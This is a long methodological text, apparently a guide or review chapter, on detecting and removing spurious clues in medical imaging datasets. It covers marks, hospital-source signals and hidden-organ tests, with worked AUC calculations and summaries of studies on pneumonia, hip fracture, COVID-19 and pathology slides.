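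Healthy scans need the same attention as diseased ones. In *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening*, a study of ultrasound for liver cancer, radiologists stored standard views for everyone but archived lesion images only if they found a lesion. A developer who looked only at the lesion images could not know that most healthy livers had no equivalent images.

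Staff forget things, and their habits vary, so the team then has to look at a random sample from each class. It should sample patients rather than images, because 300 images from 60 patients are less informative than 300 images from 300 patients. If the collection has several sources, the team should sample each one separately. Suppose 0.5% of the diseased scans come from a clinic that stamps every scan. A random sample of 300 diseased scans from the whole collection would include none from that clinic about 22% of the time (0.995<sup>300</sup>).

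Two people who do not know the diagnoses record the marks independently, because someone who knows that a photograph shows a melanoma may search it harder for ink. The images should come in random order, with file and folder names that do not reveal the diagnosis. The recorders' form lists the marks that staff mentioned and has space for others. They should see both the original image and the version that the model will receive, because preparation can cut a mark in half. *BUSClean* shows a scan in which cropping removed two of the four measuring crosses.

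Programs can extend the search to the whole collection, but the team has to check their results against the human records. *BUSClean* sharpens the edges in an ultrasound image and counts a shape as a cross if its height and width are between 10 and 70 pixels. Such rules can fail when the equipment changes. In *Whole-examination AI estimation of fetal biometrics from 20-week ultrasound scans* (2024), all the scans came from identical machines, but software updates had changed how the machines drew the crosses. Some crosses also overlapped with text or with each other. The researchers had about 40,000 images, too many to process by hand, so they trained a small network to find the crosses.

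### Tabulating marks against the label

For each mark, the team counts how many diseased and how many healthy scans carry it. Besides the ratio of the two shares, the team needs the difference between them, which determines how much the mark can contribute to a test score. If a model uses only the presence or absence of one mark, in whichever direction works better, then

AUC = ½ + ½ |P(mark | disease) − P(mark | no disease)|

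The formula again gives 0.925 for the signature detector in the earlier example. The next table applies it to published counts. The counts for rulers and black frames (the dark borders around some skin images) come from *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation*, and those for patches come from Nauta and colleagues.

| Mark | On malignant images | On benign images | Ratio | AUC from the mark alone |
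|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 29.3% | 21.1% | 1.39 | 0.54 |
| Black frame | 26.1% | 5.2% | 5.01 | 0.60 |
| Colour patch | 0% | 46.5% | 0 | 0.73 |

The ruler is the subject of a famous story, but it is the weakest of the three clues. With 300 images from each class, it would be only just detectable, because the expected difference between the classes is about 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 15.

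A mark that nobody finds in the sample may still exist in the collection. If a share *p* of the scans in a class carry the mark, the chance of drawing *n* scans without seeing it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is about 4.9%. A team that doesn't find the mark in 300 scans can therefore be 95% confident that it is on fewer than about 1% of the scans in that class. This upper limit is approximately 3/*n*, so 100 scans would give a limit of 3%, and a limit of 0.1% would require about 3,000 scans.

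This calculation assumes that the recorders notice every mark in the sample. If they overlook half of the faint ones, the limit for faint marks doubles to 2%. A second recorder helps only partly, because two people tend to overlook the same faint marks.

A mark on 1% of the diseased scans and on no healthy ones gives an AUC of only 0.505 by itself, so it cannot explain a high test score. But it could still cause a wrong prediction for every new patient whose scan has it. If staff describe a mark as rare but closely tied to the diagnosis, the team should search the whole collection for it instead of relying on a sample.

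### Writing in the header and in the picture

A medical image file usually has a header, which contains text fields such as the patient's name, the date and the machine, and pixel data, which contain the picture. Text can also be burned in, meaning that it is part of the picture. A name can appear in both the header and the picture, and removing it from one does not remove it from the other.

The team lists which header fields are filled in for each class and finds out which of them the training program reads. A field can affect the model even if the program never passes it on as text. Some fields determine how the program converts stored numbers into shades of grey, so a difference between two sources' headers can become a difference in brightness. The team also needs to check image dimensions, which were revealing in the mammography collection.

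People have to look at the pictures to find marks in the pixels, perhaps with the help of text-recognition software. The common DICOM format has a header field for whether the picture contains burned-in writing, but a machine or a person has to fill it in correctly, so an empty field doesn't mean the picture has no writing. Some systems keep arrows and measurements in a separate layer that the viewing software draws over the picture. Exporting the file can delete this layer or burn it into the picture, so the inventory has to cover the exported files.

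Removing one kind of mark may leave another. The liver-cancer researchers cropped their ultrasound images to the fan-shaped scanning area, which removed the patient information around it but not the measuring marks inside it. They had to build a second program to remove those marks.

### What an inventory cannot catch

An inventory contains only the marks that people can see and think to record. *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019) describes an experiment that shows this limit. The researchers blanked out the inside of each skin lesion, then hid its border under a box, and finally made the boxes the same size so that they no longer revealed the lesion's diameter. Networks trained on what remained still classified the lesions much better than chance, even when tested on a different dataset.

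*CAMEO* attributes the experiment's result to rulers, ink and similar marks. A follow-up, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020), hand-labels 3,466 images for seven possible shortcuts, including rulers, ink, dark corners and patches. None correlated strongly with the diagnosis by itself. The networks may have combined many weak clues, but the researchers thought it more likely that the real shortcuts were hard to find. The skin around a lesion may also contain some medical information, so the networks were not necessarily relying only on shortcuts.

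Some traces of a scan's source are far too small for anyone to list on a form. Pirazzi cites a 2023 study by Compton and colleagues in which a model identified with 100% accuracy which hospital had produced a chest X-ray. It was still right 99.6% of the time when the researchers gave it only an 8-by-8-pixel patch of each image.

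## Checking whether the data give the diagnosis away before training

An inventory misses the clues that people can't see. Before training the diagnostic model, developers can look for these clues by training small throwaway models on inputs that should contain little or nothing about the disease and testing how well they predict the diagnosis. They can also train one to recognise where a scan came from.

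| Check | Input | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| File data | Hospital, machine, date, image size and so on, without the picture | Diagnosis |
| Source recognition | The whole scan | Source |
| Hidden organ | The scan with the organ blacked out | Diagnosis |
| Mark alone | Only the mark, or only the border of the scan | Diagnosis |

Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues (2021) argue for early tests of this kind in *Detecting Spurious Correlations With Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems*, using a classifier for pancreatic cancer on CT scans as their example. They reason that clinical validation takes a long time and developers should not keep reusing the same validation data, so it helps to know beforehand whether a model performs well for the wrong reasons.

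In every check, all scans of one patient must go into either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the model can recognise the patient. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* warns that neural networks can find chance associations even in random numbers, so only the score on held-back patients counts. Repeating the check after shuffling the diagnoses among the patients is also worthwhile. The AUC should then be about 0.5, and if it isn't, the test procedure contains a mistake.

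Small test sets produce AUCs above 0.5 by luck. If a model has learned nothing, and the test set has *n*<sub>1</sub> diseased and *n*<sub>0</sub> healthy patients with one scan each, the standard error of its AUC is approximately

√[(*n*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>0</sub> + 1) / (12 *n*<sub>1</sub> *n*<sub>0</sub>)]

With 100 patients in each group, the standard error of the AUC under chance is 0.041, so anything between about 0.42 and 0.58 is compatible with chance. With 1,000 in each group, the range narrows to 0.475 to 0.525. Toufah and colleagues use a threshold of 0.60 for investigating a dataset, which therefore suits small test sets. In a large test set, an AUC of 0.56 is already a real clue, though a weak one.

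### Predicting the diagnosis from file data

The developers make a table with one row per scan and columns for the hospital, department, machine, date, image dimensions, file size and any header fields from the inventory. They also include patient numbers, which strongly predicted the diagnosis in KDD Cup 2008. They then train a simple model, such as a logistic regression, to predict the diagnosis from each column separately and from all of them together. This takes minutes, so it makes sense to do it first.

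The best-known example of what this check can find is a study of pneumonia on chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 films from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from Indiana. The share of films with pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers ranked the NIH and Mount Sinai test films by the hospital's pneumonia rate alone, without using the images, and got an AUC of 0.861.

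This figure follows from the formula for a single mark. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia films from the two hospitals and 20% of the others, so the AUC should be ½ + ½ (0.91 − 0.20), or about 0.86. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached a higher AUC, 0.931, on the combined films, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's films alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. The combined figure is higher than either because about 73% of the pairs that make up the AUC consist of a pneumonia film from Mount Sinai and one without pneumonia from the NIH, and a model can rank such a pair correctly by recognising the hospital.

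In Indiana, which had contributed no training data, the same network scored 0.815, slightly higher than its score within either of the hospitals it was trained on. The drop from 0.931 is therefore more accurately read as a sign that the combined test had exaggerated the network's ability to detect pneumonia, though people often take it as a model failing at a new hospital. Networks trained at only one hospital give clearer evidence of trouble elsewhere. The NIH network fell from 0.750 on NIH films to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai network fell from 0.802 on its own hospital's films to 0.717 at the NIH. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but with only 39 pneumonia films there, the test could easily have missed a decline.

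Hospital data can even predict a diagnosis better than the image does. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019), which Toufah and colleagues cite, examined 23,557 hip X-rays, about 3% of which showed a fracture. A model that used only hospital process variables, such as the department, the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89. The AUC was 0.79 with patient data (age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls) and 0.78 with the image alone. Adding the image to the process variables did not improve the predictions. The study used only variables known when the technologist took the X-ray, so it followed the rule that inputs must predate the decision.

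A high AUC from file data can be a false alarm. A column filled in after the diagnosis, such as the time of the final report, may predict the diagnosis very well, but it does no harm if the diagnostic model never receives the column and the image contains no trace of it. Disease rates may also really differ between sources, as in the earlier example of the clinic and the screening service. Developers should report the model's performance within each source, whether or not they let the model use that difference.

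It helps to find out why the rates differ. Most of the Mount Sinai films came from portable bedside machines, while all the Indiana films were of outpatients. But the program that read the Mount Sinai reports counted a film as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two hospitals. Some of the difference in rates may therefore come from the labels rather than the patients.

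### Predicting the source from the picture

The hospital, department or machine recorded in a scan's file can mislead an image classifier only if it can be detected from the image itself. To check, developers train a network on the same scans to predict these details instead of the diagnosis. They should use only healthy scans, as the KDD Cup winners did, or the same proportion of diseased scans from each source, so that the network can't use signs of disease to guess the source.

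Zech and colleagues found that a network correctly identified which hospital system had produced 99.95% of the NIH test films, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai films and 95.6% of the Indiana films. The metal side marker was particularly influential, but cropping it out would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided a sample of 100 NIH films into 49 regions each, an average of about 36 regions per film were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

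Another network classified Mount Sinai's portable films by department and got all 5,805 ward films and all 449 emergency films right. The researchers found out why only when they looked through the images. The two departments had machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency films with the brightness reversed, so that air looked white. The emergency films also carried distinctive text. A developer who builds a model for a single hospital can therefore have the same problem as one who combines data from several.

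Developers who start from a pre-trained network, one that has already learned to classify other images, can do this check with less computation. They run each scan through the network once, save the numbers it produces as features, and train a simple classifier on these features for every variable in the table. Badgeley and colleagues did this with a network trained on everyday photographs. Besides the scanner model, they could predict the manufacturer with an AUC of 0.98 and the priority of the order with an AUC of 0.79. All 20 variables they tried, including fracture, were predictable to some extent. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents software for finding shortcuts in such features, warns that a pre-trained network can pass its shortcuts on to the many models that developers build on it.

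A Dartmouth study suggests how much networks can predict from such traces. Hill, Schilling and colleagues trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays from a US study of osteoarthritis, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. The AUC was 0.63 for predicting who avoided refried beans and 0.73 for beer, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. Dartmouth Health attributes such predictions to differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site markers. When the researchers tried to eliminate these cues, the networks learned other hidden patterns, and one network could predict the year an X-ray was taken.

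Some of the signal for beer may have come from the patients' bodies. Men's knees are larger on average, so if the men in the study drank more beer, knee size would help predict drinking. Even so, a developer can run a similar test by choosing an implausible target from the patients' records and training the same network to predict it. If the network reaches an AUC of 0.73 for beer, an AUC of 0.75 for a disease is not good evidence that it has learned to detect the disease.

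Source recognition raises false alarms more often than the other checks because it almost always succeeds. Pathology slides carry traces of their hospital too. A network may also recognise a source by who its patients are, for example if one dataset contains only children. Failure to recognise the source is more informative, but only if the network could have found a trace. The team can test this by adding a faint mark to all scans from one source and checking that the network detects it.

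### Why a model may not use a source it can recognise

Knowing an image's source helps a diagnostic model only if the source also predicts the diagnosis, so a network's ability to identify the source does not show that a diagnostic model uses it. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of the portable films from the wards showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department, which supplied only 7% of the total. From these figures, the department alone gives an AUC of about 0.51, so a pneumonia model that recognised the department every time would gain almost nothing from it.

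Zech and colleagues tested the connection directly by varying the disease rate at each hospital. They assembled five collections of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. In each collection, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the division of those cases between the hospitals varied. The column for the hospital alone in the following table shows the results of the formula for a single mark at these rates.

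| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | Network's AUC at the two hospitals | Network's AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The films came from the same hospitals in every row, so the hospital should have been about equally recognisable throughout. The networks' scores at those hospitals rose only when the hospital also predicted pneumonia, which is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict it. The evidence that they then did worse in Indiana is weaker, again because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia films. The 95% confidence intervals there, 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced collection and 0.552 to 0.730 for the one in the top row, overlap considerably.

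A model may also ignore a useful source because the disease is easy enough to see. Badgeley and colleagues looked for this by changing the test set. They matched each fracture film to the most similar film without a fracture, first by age and sex, then by all the patient variables, and finally by the process variables as well. In the final set, neither the scanner nor the priority of the order helped much to predict a fracture.

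| Test set | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| All test films | 0.78 |
| Random films without fracture | 0.77 |
| Matched by age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched by all patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched by patient and process variables | 0.52 |

The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the model was no better than guessing. Matching by age and sex, as most researchers would think to do, had revealed nothing.

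Another hip-fracture model, by Gale and colleagues, performed very differently on the same test, with an AUC of 0.99 on both randomly selected and matched films. The model evidently did not depend on the variables used for matching, but there were fewer of them this time, so it could have relied on something the researchers didn't record. Gale's team had trained it on about twice as many films, with a higher proportion of fractures. A separate network first cropped each film to the hip joint, which removed most of the border, and the classifier then received the joint at high resolution.

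The design of Badgeley's model probably made it unusually dependent on the scanner. The researchers reduced each film to just ten numbers that captured the largest differences between films, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of them. A thin fracture line is a small difference, so much of the information about it may have been lost before training began. The model also had only 572 fracture films to learn from. The study demonstrates that nearly all of a model's apparent skill can come from patient and process variables, but not that this is true of most fracture models.

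Matching can also make the films without fractures harder to classify, because patients who resemble fracture patients in every recorded way may have other injuries or old fractures. That alone could explain a moderate drop in AUC, but a drop to 0.52 is difficult to explain this way.

### Hiding the organ

For this check, the developers black out the organ in every scan, train a model to predict the diagnosis from what remains, and test it on scans with the same part blacked out. They compare its AUC with 0.5, which is chance level, and with the AUC of the same type of model on whole scans. The organ has to be blacked out in the training scans as well as the test scans, because a model trained only on whole scans may make odd predictions when large areas are black.

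In early 2020, many researchers trained models to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Most took their COVID-19 films from one public collection, built with contributions from doctors around the world, and their other films from elsewhere. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) tested whether a network could tell this collection from three other datasets with the lungs covered. They resized each film so that its shorter side measured 360 pixels and placed a 300-by-300-pixel black square over the middle, which hides about 69% of a square film. Their network predicted the dataset rather than the disease, but the two tasks are the same if all the COVID-19 films come from one dataset.

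The AUC for telling the COVID-19 collection from the other datasets ranged from 0.928 to 0.993, and the AUC for telling any two of the others apart was 0.999. The researchers then evened out the contrast and cropped the films to similar proportions, because differences in either might reveal the dataset. After these adjustments, and with a somewhat smaller square, the lowest AUC was still 0.921. But the network recognised only 88 of the 144 films in the COVID-19 collection with the largest square, and only 59 after the adjustments. The AUCs were high mainly because it rarely mistook a film from another dataset for one from the COVID-19 collection.

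Maguolo and Nanni also looked for a fairer way to test COVID-19 models. They trained a network on the COVID-19 collection and two other datasets, with the lungs still hidden, and tested it on new COVID-19 films and the dataset they had left out. A fair test should give an AUC of 0.5, since the lungs were hidden. They got 0.68, 0.62 and 0.36, depending on which dataset they left out. The 0.36 came from leaving out a dataset of children's X-rays, which looked so unlike the other films that the network tended to assign them to the COVID-19 collection. An AUC well below 0.5 is therefore as much of a warning in this check as one well above it.

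They recommend that users of the COVID-19 collection report the score of a model that recognises only the source, so that readers can judge how much the lungs contribute. Such a score would have been useful in the studies they review. One team reported 98% accuracy on 50 COVID-19 films from the collection and 50 healthy films from the children's dataset, but its model could have succeeded by telling adults from children. Another team collected its own films of both kinds and got an AUC of only 0.80. The two figures are not directly comparable, but the lower one is more believable, especially since COVID-19 models trained on mixed datasets did poorly at new hospitals.

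Hiding the organ can also reveal clues within a single dataset. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) used 93,203 chest X-rays from the public PadChest dataset and five diagnoses, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and effusion (fluid around the lungs). They trained separate networks on whole X-rays, on X-rays without the lungs and on the lungs alone, separating the lungs from the rest of the image either along their exact outline or with a rectangle around them. Even with the rectangle blacked out, the AUC was at least 0.74 for every diagnosis.

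They repeated the experiment with 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, in which doctors look for glaucoma at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The networks had an AUC of 0.68 on whole photographs and 0.78 on the disc alone. As one would hope, the AUC fell when the researchers removed the disc, to 0.58 when they cut along its exact outline and to 0.44 when they cut out a rectangle around it.

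### Clinical information outside the organ and in its outline

A correct diagnosis from an image without the organ doesn't prove leakage, because disease can be visible outside the organ. In the PadChest experiment, the heart lies largely outside the outline of the lungs, so a network can legitimately diagnose an enlarged heart from a film "without lungs". Fluid around a lung (effusion) looks white on an X-ray, and a program that outlines lungs may leave the white area out. This could explain why, for effusion, the network trained on whole films had an AUC of only 0.47 when it received just the lungs within their exact outline, but 0.91 when it received the rectangle around them.

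Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident to diagnose some of the altered films. In those with the lungs removed, he found two of the 35 cases of the five diagnoses. One was an enlarged heart, still visible between the missing lungs. The researchers think this supports their view that the networks relied on irrelevant features. The support is modest because he was only one reader, he also had difficulty with whole films, and a network may detect real signs of illness that doctors do not use.

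Developers who get a good AUC with the organ blacked out should therefore consult clinicians before calling it leakage. If the clinicians can name a sign of disease that is still visible, the developers black that out too and train again. If the AUC remains high, they can repeat the check on films from one department and one machine. A signal that then disappears came from differences between departments or machines. One that persists may still come from a tube, a pacemaker, or the patient's build or position, and deciding whether the model may use these requires medical judgement.

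Testing at another hospital can help to distinguish signs of disease from local clues, since the signs should still predict the diagnosis there. The networks that Sourget and colleagues trained on films with the lungs blacked out had AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.63 on 22,004 films from a different dataset. However, the new films were whole, and it would have been fairer to black out the lungs in them too. The networks trained on whole films also did poorly, with AUCs between 0.56 and 0.72.

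The shape of the blacked-out area can also give the diagnosis away. If it follows the organ exactly, it reveals the organ's size and shape, and disease can change both. In the eye photographs, the researchers enlarged the outlines for only one group, either glaucoma or healthy. Even at the smallest enlargement, the network trained on the disc alone separated the groups perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. It had apparently learned to associate the size of the visible disc with glaucoma, although doctors do not diagnose glaucoma from disc size alone.

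A rectangle fitted to each organ hides its shape but not its size, so the researchers who blanked out skin lesions eventually made all their boxes the same size. For scans, the safest choice is one rectangle of fixed size and position, large enough to cover the organ in every patient. If that would hide nearly everything, the developers can train a model on the outlines alone, drawn as white shapes on a black background. If this model predicts the diagnosis with an AUC of 0.75, then an AUC of 0.75 on scans with the organ cut out along its outline is no evidence of a clue in the background. The outline may be a legitimate sign of disease, for example if a lung has collapsed, but it still makes the result of the check impossible to interpret.

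The programs that draw the outlines can also distort the sample. Sourget's team discarded films on which the lungs were poorly outlined. If such a program fails more often on badly diseased lungs, the check will exclude many of the patients who matter most.

### Predicting the diagnosis from the mark alone

In this test, the developers keep only the part of the scan that they suspect and train a model to predict the diagnosis from it. For a mark, they cut out a fixed-size window around the mark and place the window on a black background. If a scan has no mark, they cut the window from the same position as in a scan that has one. For the border, they keep a narrow strip around the edge and blacken the rest. The study of side markers on X-rays of arms and hands included such an experiment.

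A network trained on the markers themselves can reveal leakage that the inventory misses. The inventory records only whether a film has a marker, which predicts nothing if every film has one. The network can also use the markers' style, position and initials, which may differ between a department with many sick patients and one with few.

False alarms can occur when the window contains more than the mark. A strip along the edge of a chest X-ray, for example, also shows part of the shoulders and how much of the film the patient fills. Developers can check for this by painting over the mark and training again on the same windows. If the AUC stays the same, the information about the diagnosis comes from the area around the mark. An AUC of 0.5 for one mark doesn't rule out leakage from others, and the side markers on Zech's films show that removing a single mark may achieve little.

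These methods can easily miss marks on the organ. Blacking out the lungs also hides a chest tube that crosses them, and the tube may not be recorded in the file data. A dataset full of tubes could therefore pass these checks unless the inventory lists the tubes and someone cuts them out of the images to check them separately.

### Results that should stop a project

Developers should write down their limits before running the checks, because it is easy to find reasons to continue afterwards. An AUC of 0.60 from file data or a mark is a reason to look for the cause, but usually not a reason to abandon the dataset.

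Training should not go ahead if all the diseased scans come from one source and all the healthy ones from another, and a network can tell the sources apart. No test within such a dataset can show whether a model is detecting the disease or recognising the source. Matching can't help either, because no source has both kinds of patient, so the project needs new scans.

The data may still be usable if file data predict the diagnosis about as well as the image does, but every source has both diseased and healthy patients. Badgeley's hip X-rays are an example. The developers should build a matched test set instead of relying on the ordinary test score, and proceed only if there are enough patients for it. If a first model scores close to 0.5 on the matched scans, as Badgeley's did, it is not ready for further development on that data.

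A third reason to stop is that a model does nearly as well when a fixed rectangle hides the organ as it does on whole scans, and clinicians can't explain why. A bigger network will not solve this, since it can use the same clue.

If images reveal which hospital they came from, that alone is not enough reason to call off training. In Zech's study, one network could identify the two hospitals almost without error. Yet when the team gave both hospitals the same pneumonia rate, a network trained on their films to detect pneumonia scored 0.739 at those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana.

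## Collecting, cleaning and splitting the data

The surest way to stop a model from using a clue is to collect scans in which the clue doesn't predict the diagnosis. If the scans already exist, developers can remove only the marks they know about. Reserving whole hospitals for testing is the weakest measure, because the model may still learn to recognise the hospitals it was trained on. It mainly stops that shortcut from inflating the test score.

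### Collecting from one stream

Diseased and healthy scans should come from patients referred to the same department for the same reason, in the same period, and scanned on the same machines. Developers first define this group, for instance all women who had a mammogram for a new lump at one clinic in 2024 and 2025, and only then look up who had cancer. The organisers of KDD Cup 2008 instead added patients from another period because those patients had cancer.

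If the disease is rare, the developers can keep every diseased scan and sample the healthy ones separately for each machine and month. Suppose one machine produced 12 cancer scans in March and another produced three. If the developers draw four healthy scans for each cancer scan, they take 48 from the first machine and 12 from the second, all from March. One scan in five then shows cancer on either machine, so recognising the machine doesn't help the model predict cancer. The sample overstates how common cancer is, so the developers have to correct for this before anyone reads the model's scores as probabilities.

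Matching of this kind balances only the variables that the archive records. Some of the women with cancer may have come back for extra images because the first one looked suspicious, and some of their later images will show a biopsy clip. The developers should therefore take the first image from each patient's visit, whatever happened next.

They also need the image as it was before anyone read or signed it. The safest arrangement is a server that stores a copy as soon as the machine sends the image, but this helps only with future scans. For older scans, the archive may hold an unmarked original beside the marked version. Using marked versions where originals are missing can bring the leak back, because originals may be more common in one class. Pathology laboratories can wipe a slide before scanning it. In *GrandQC*, Weng, Seper and colleagues (2024) regard most pen marks on scanned slides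 as avoidable and attribute them to poor preparation before scanning.

### When a second hospital makes things worse

Developers who run short of scans often add a dataset from another hospital. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this practice in *When More is Less*, using four public chest X-ray datasets (MIMIC, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest) and nine diagnostic targets, such as pneumonia. They trained one model on films from a single hospital and another on films from two, then tested both models on held-back patients from both hospitals. They divided the test films into four groups, diseased and healthy at each hospital, and recorded each model's accuracy on the group where it did worst.

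Adding the second hospital reduced this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (about 43%), which is surprising because half of the test groups came from that hospital. When the researchers kept the number of training films constant, the share rose to 51%.

They attribute the damage to differences in disease rates between hospitals, which make the hospital a clue to the diagnosis, as in Zech's study. Pneumonia, for example, appears on 6.8% of the MIMIC films and 1.3% of the NIH films. A model that uses this clue does better on MIMIC patients with pneumonia and NIH patients without it, and worse on the other two groups. Accuracy shifted in this way in 37 of the 47 harmful cases.

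A general drop in scores probably contributed too. Adding a hospital with little disease tends to lower a model's scores for all patients, so at a fixed threshold the model misses more disease even if it doesn't use the hospital as a cue. The median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was only 16%, which suggests that the threshold was far too high for such a rare finding. But lower scores alone would not consistently help one pair of groups and harm the other, so the hospital shortcut remains the better explanation for most of the 37 cases.

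Compton and colleagues also measured how little of a film a network needs to identify its source. From a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, the network could tell MIMIC and CheXpert films from NIH and PadChest films with 99.6% accuracy. Pirazzi quotes this figure, but it applies to a choice between two pairs of datasets. When choosing among all four datasets, the network was 73.0% accurate with the same patch and 99.4% accurate with a patch of 128 by 128 pixels (guessing would give 25%). The patches came from the centre of the film, so cropping the border would not have hidden the source.

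The usual remedy is to balance the datasets by discarding healthy films from the hospital with less disease until the rates match. To raise the NIH's pneumonia rate to MIMIC's, for example, a developer would have to discard about 81% of the NIH films. Balancing improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital's data had hurt, but the balanced model beat the one trained on a single hospital in only 33 of the 47. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 cases where the second hospital's data had helped, probably because of the lost films.

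Developers should therefore use the single-hospital model as the baseline and compare the models in all four groups instead of looking only at a pooled AUC. For most diseases in the study, the risk was greatest when the disease was much less common at the added hospital than at the original one.

### Cropping, covering and painting out

Cropping cuts off the part of the image with the mark. Covering puts a plain patch over the mark, and painting out replaces it with a program's estimate of what was underneath. Developers should apply the same method to every scan, so that the removal doesn't itself become a clue to the label, as it did in the INFORMS contest.

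If a mark always appears in the same corner, researchers can cover that corner on every scan. If the position varies, they can cover each mark with a patch and add a patch to each unmarked scan, copying its size and position from a randomly chosen marked scan. The hospital then has to run the same program on new patients' scans, or the model will receive images unlike any it was trained on. The checks for clues are worth repeating on the cleaned data, including one in which the model receives only the shapes of the patches.

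The study of bone X-rays reported by Physics World is a good test of covering the marks on films. In *Deep Learning Algorithms for Interpretation of Upper Extremity Radiographs* (2022), Paul Yi and his collaborators used 40,561 films from a public Stanford dataset to train three networks to tell abnormal films from normal ones. The first network received the original films, the second received the films with a black box over the left/right markers and initials, and the third received only the markers and initials.

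| Input | AUC |
|---|---|
| Film with the text visible | 0.844 |
| Film with the text covered | 0.857 |
| Text alone | 0.638 |

The gain from covering the text was small but statistically significant (*p* = 0.02). It is also a little odd, because the text predicted the diagnosis in this dataset, so a network with access to it should, if anything, have scored slightly higher. The text may have kept the network from making full use of better evidence in the bones, or the difference may partly reflect chance variation between training runs.

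A radiologist also examined heat maps for 500 test films. For the network trained on the original films, the maps highlighted the text in 89% of cases. For the one trained on films with the text covered, they highlighted bones and other anatomy in 91%. Heat maps respond strongly to sharp edges, which may explain some of the highlighting of text, but the black boxes over the text also have sharp edges and were highlighted much less. Covering the text therefore probably did shift the network's focus towards anatomy.

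The covered films may still have contained clues. A black box shows where the technologist put the marker and roughly how large it was. Differences between machines also remain in the rest of the film, as Compton's central patches show. The AUC of 0.857 comes from films in the same dataset as the training films, so it doesn't show whether the network would do equally well elsewhere.

### Removing pen marks from pathology slides

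A scanned slide is far too large for most networks to process at once, so developers cut it into small tiles. *SliDL*, which presents software for this work, recommends removing tiles with pen marks or other artefacts. *Fully Automatic Content-Aware Tiling Pipeline for Pathology Whole Slide Images* (2024) describes a pipeline that scores each tile for red, green, blue and dark ink, discards only those that score above a limit such as 0.9, and sends the others to a program that paints out the ink.

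Both approaches have drawbacks. Pathologists often draw along the edge of a tumour, so discarding inked tiles removes tissue from where the disease is, and mostly from slides with cancer. *Restoration of marker occluded hematoxylin and eosin stained whole slide histology images* (2019) reports that painting out the ink on one slide made another 94,000 cell nuclei detectable, 20% of the slide's total.

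However, the network partly makes up the tissue it paints in. In the same study, a human expert could distinguish 30% of the repaired patches from clean ones, and a classifier might recognise more. If most of the repaired slides show cancer, the classifier can use signs of repair instead of ink as a clue to the disease.

A program has to find pen ink before it can discard or repair it, and older methods search by colour. According to *Rapid artefact removal and H&E-stained tissue segmentation*, the pen filters in a common software package worked best on blue ink, missed most green and orange ink, and left the edges of pen marks in every colour. Those thin edges may be enough for a classifier to learn from. The paper's own method rejected the artefacts on all but one of 30 affected slides. The exception was marked in pink pen, which is close in colour to the pink dye that laboratories use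 on the tissue.

Newer detectors are neural networks with high published scores. Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2025) report in *HistoART* an AUC of 0.995 for separating clean patches of tissue from those with artefacts. Only 170 of the 10,258 test patches had pen on them, so this score is little evidence of how well the detector finds ink. The GrandQC program of Weng and colleagues outlines pen marks, folds, blur and other faults. Its outlines of clean tissue had a Dice score of 0.919 to 0.938 (twice the area shared by the program's and a human's outlines, divided by the sum of their areas). The test slides came from one department, where a technician had produced the faults on purpose.

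Agasi, Gourley and colleagues (2026), in *The APL Doesn't Fall Far From The Tree*, compared both programs with their own method, APL, on 15 slides of ovarian cancer from Edinburgh. APL needs no labelled examples and looks for groups of tiles that are unusual within the collection. Only 0.8% of the tiles had pen marks, so they measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged tiles that have ink on them, averaged over different thresholds. Random guessing would score 0.008.

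| Detector | Score for pen marks |
|---|---|
| GrandQC | 0.03 |
| HistoART | 0.25 |
| APL | 0.44 |

GrandQC often classified sharp tissue as blurred, which may explain much of its low score. Even with APL's score of 0.44, developers would have to leave ink on the slides or discard a lot of clean tissue. On slides from several American hospitals, APL was worse than HistoART at detecting artefacts in general. It also flagged dead tissue, which can be part of the disease.

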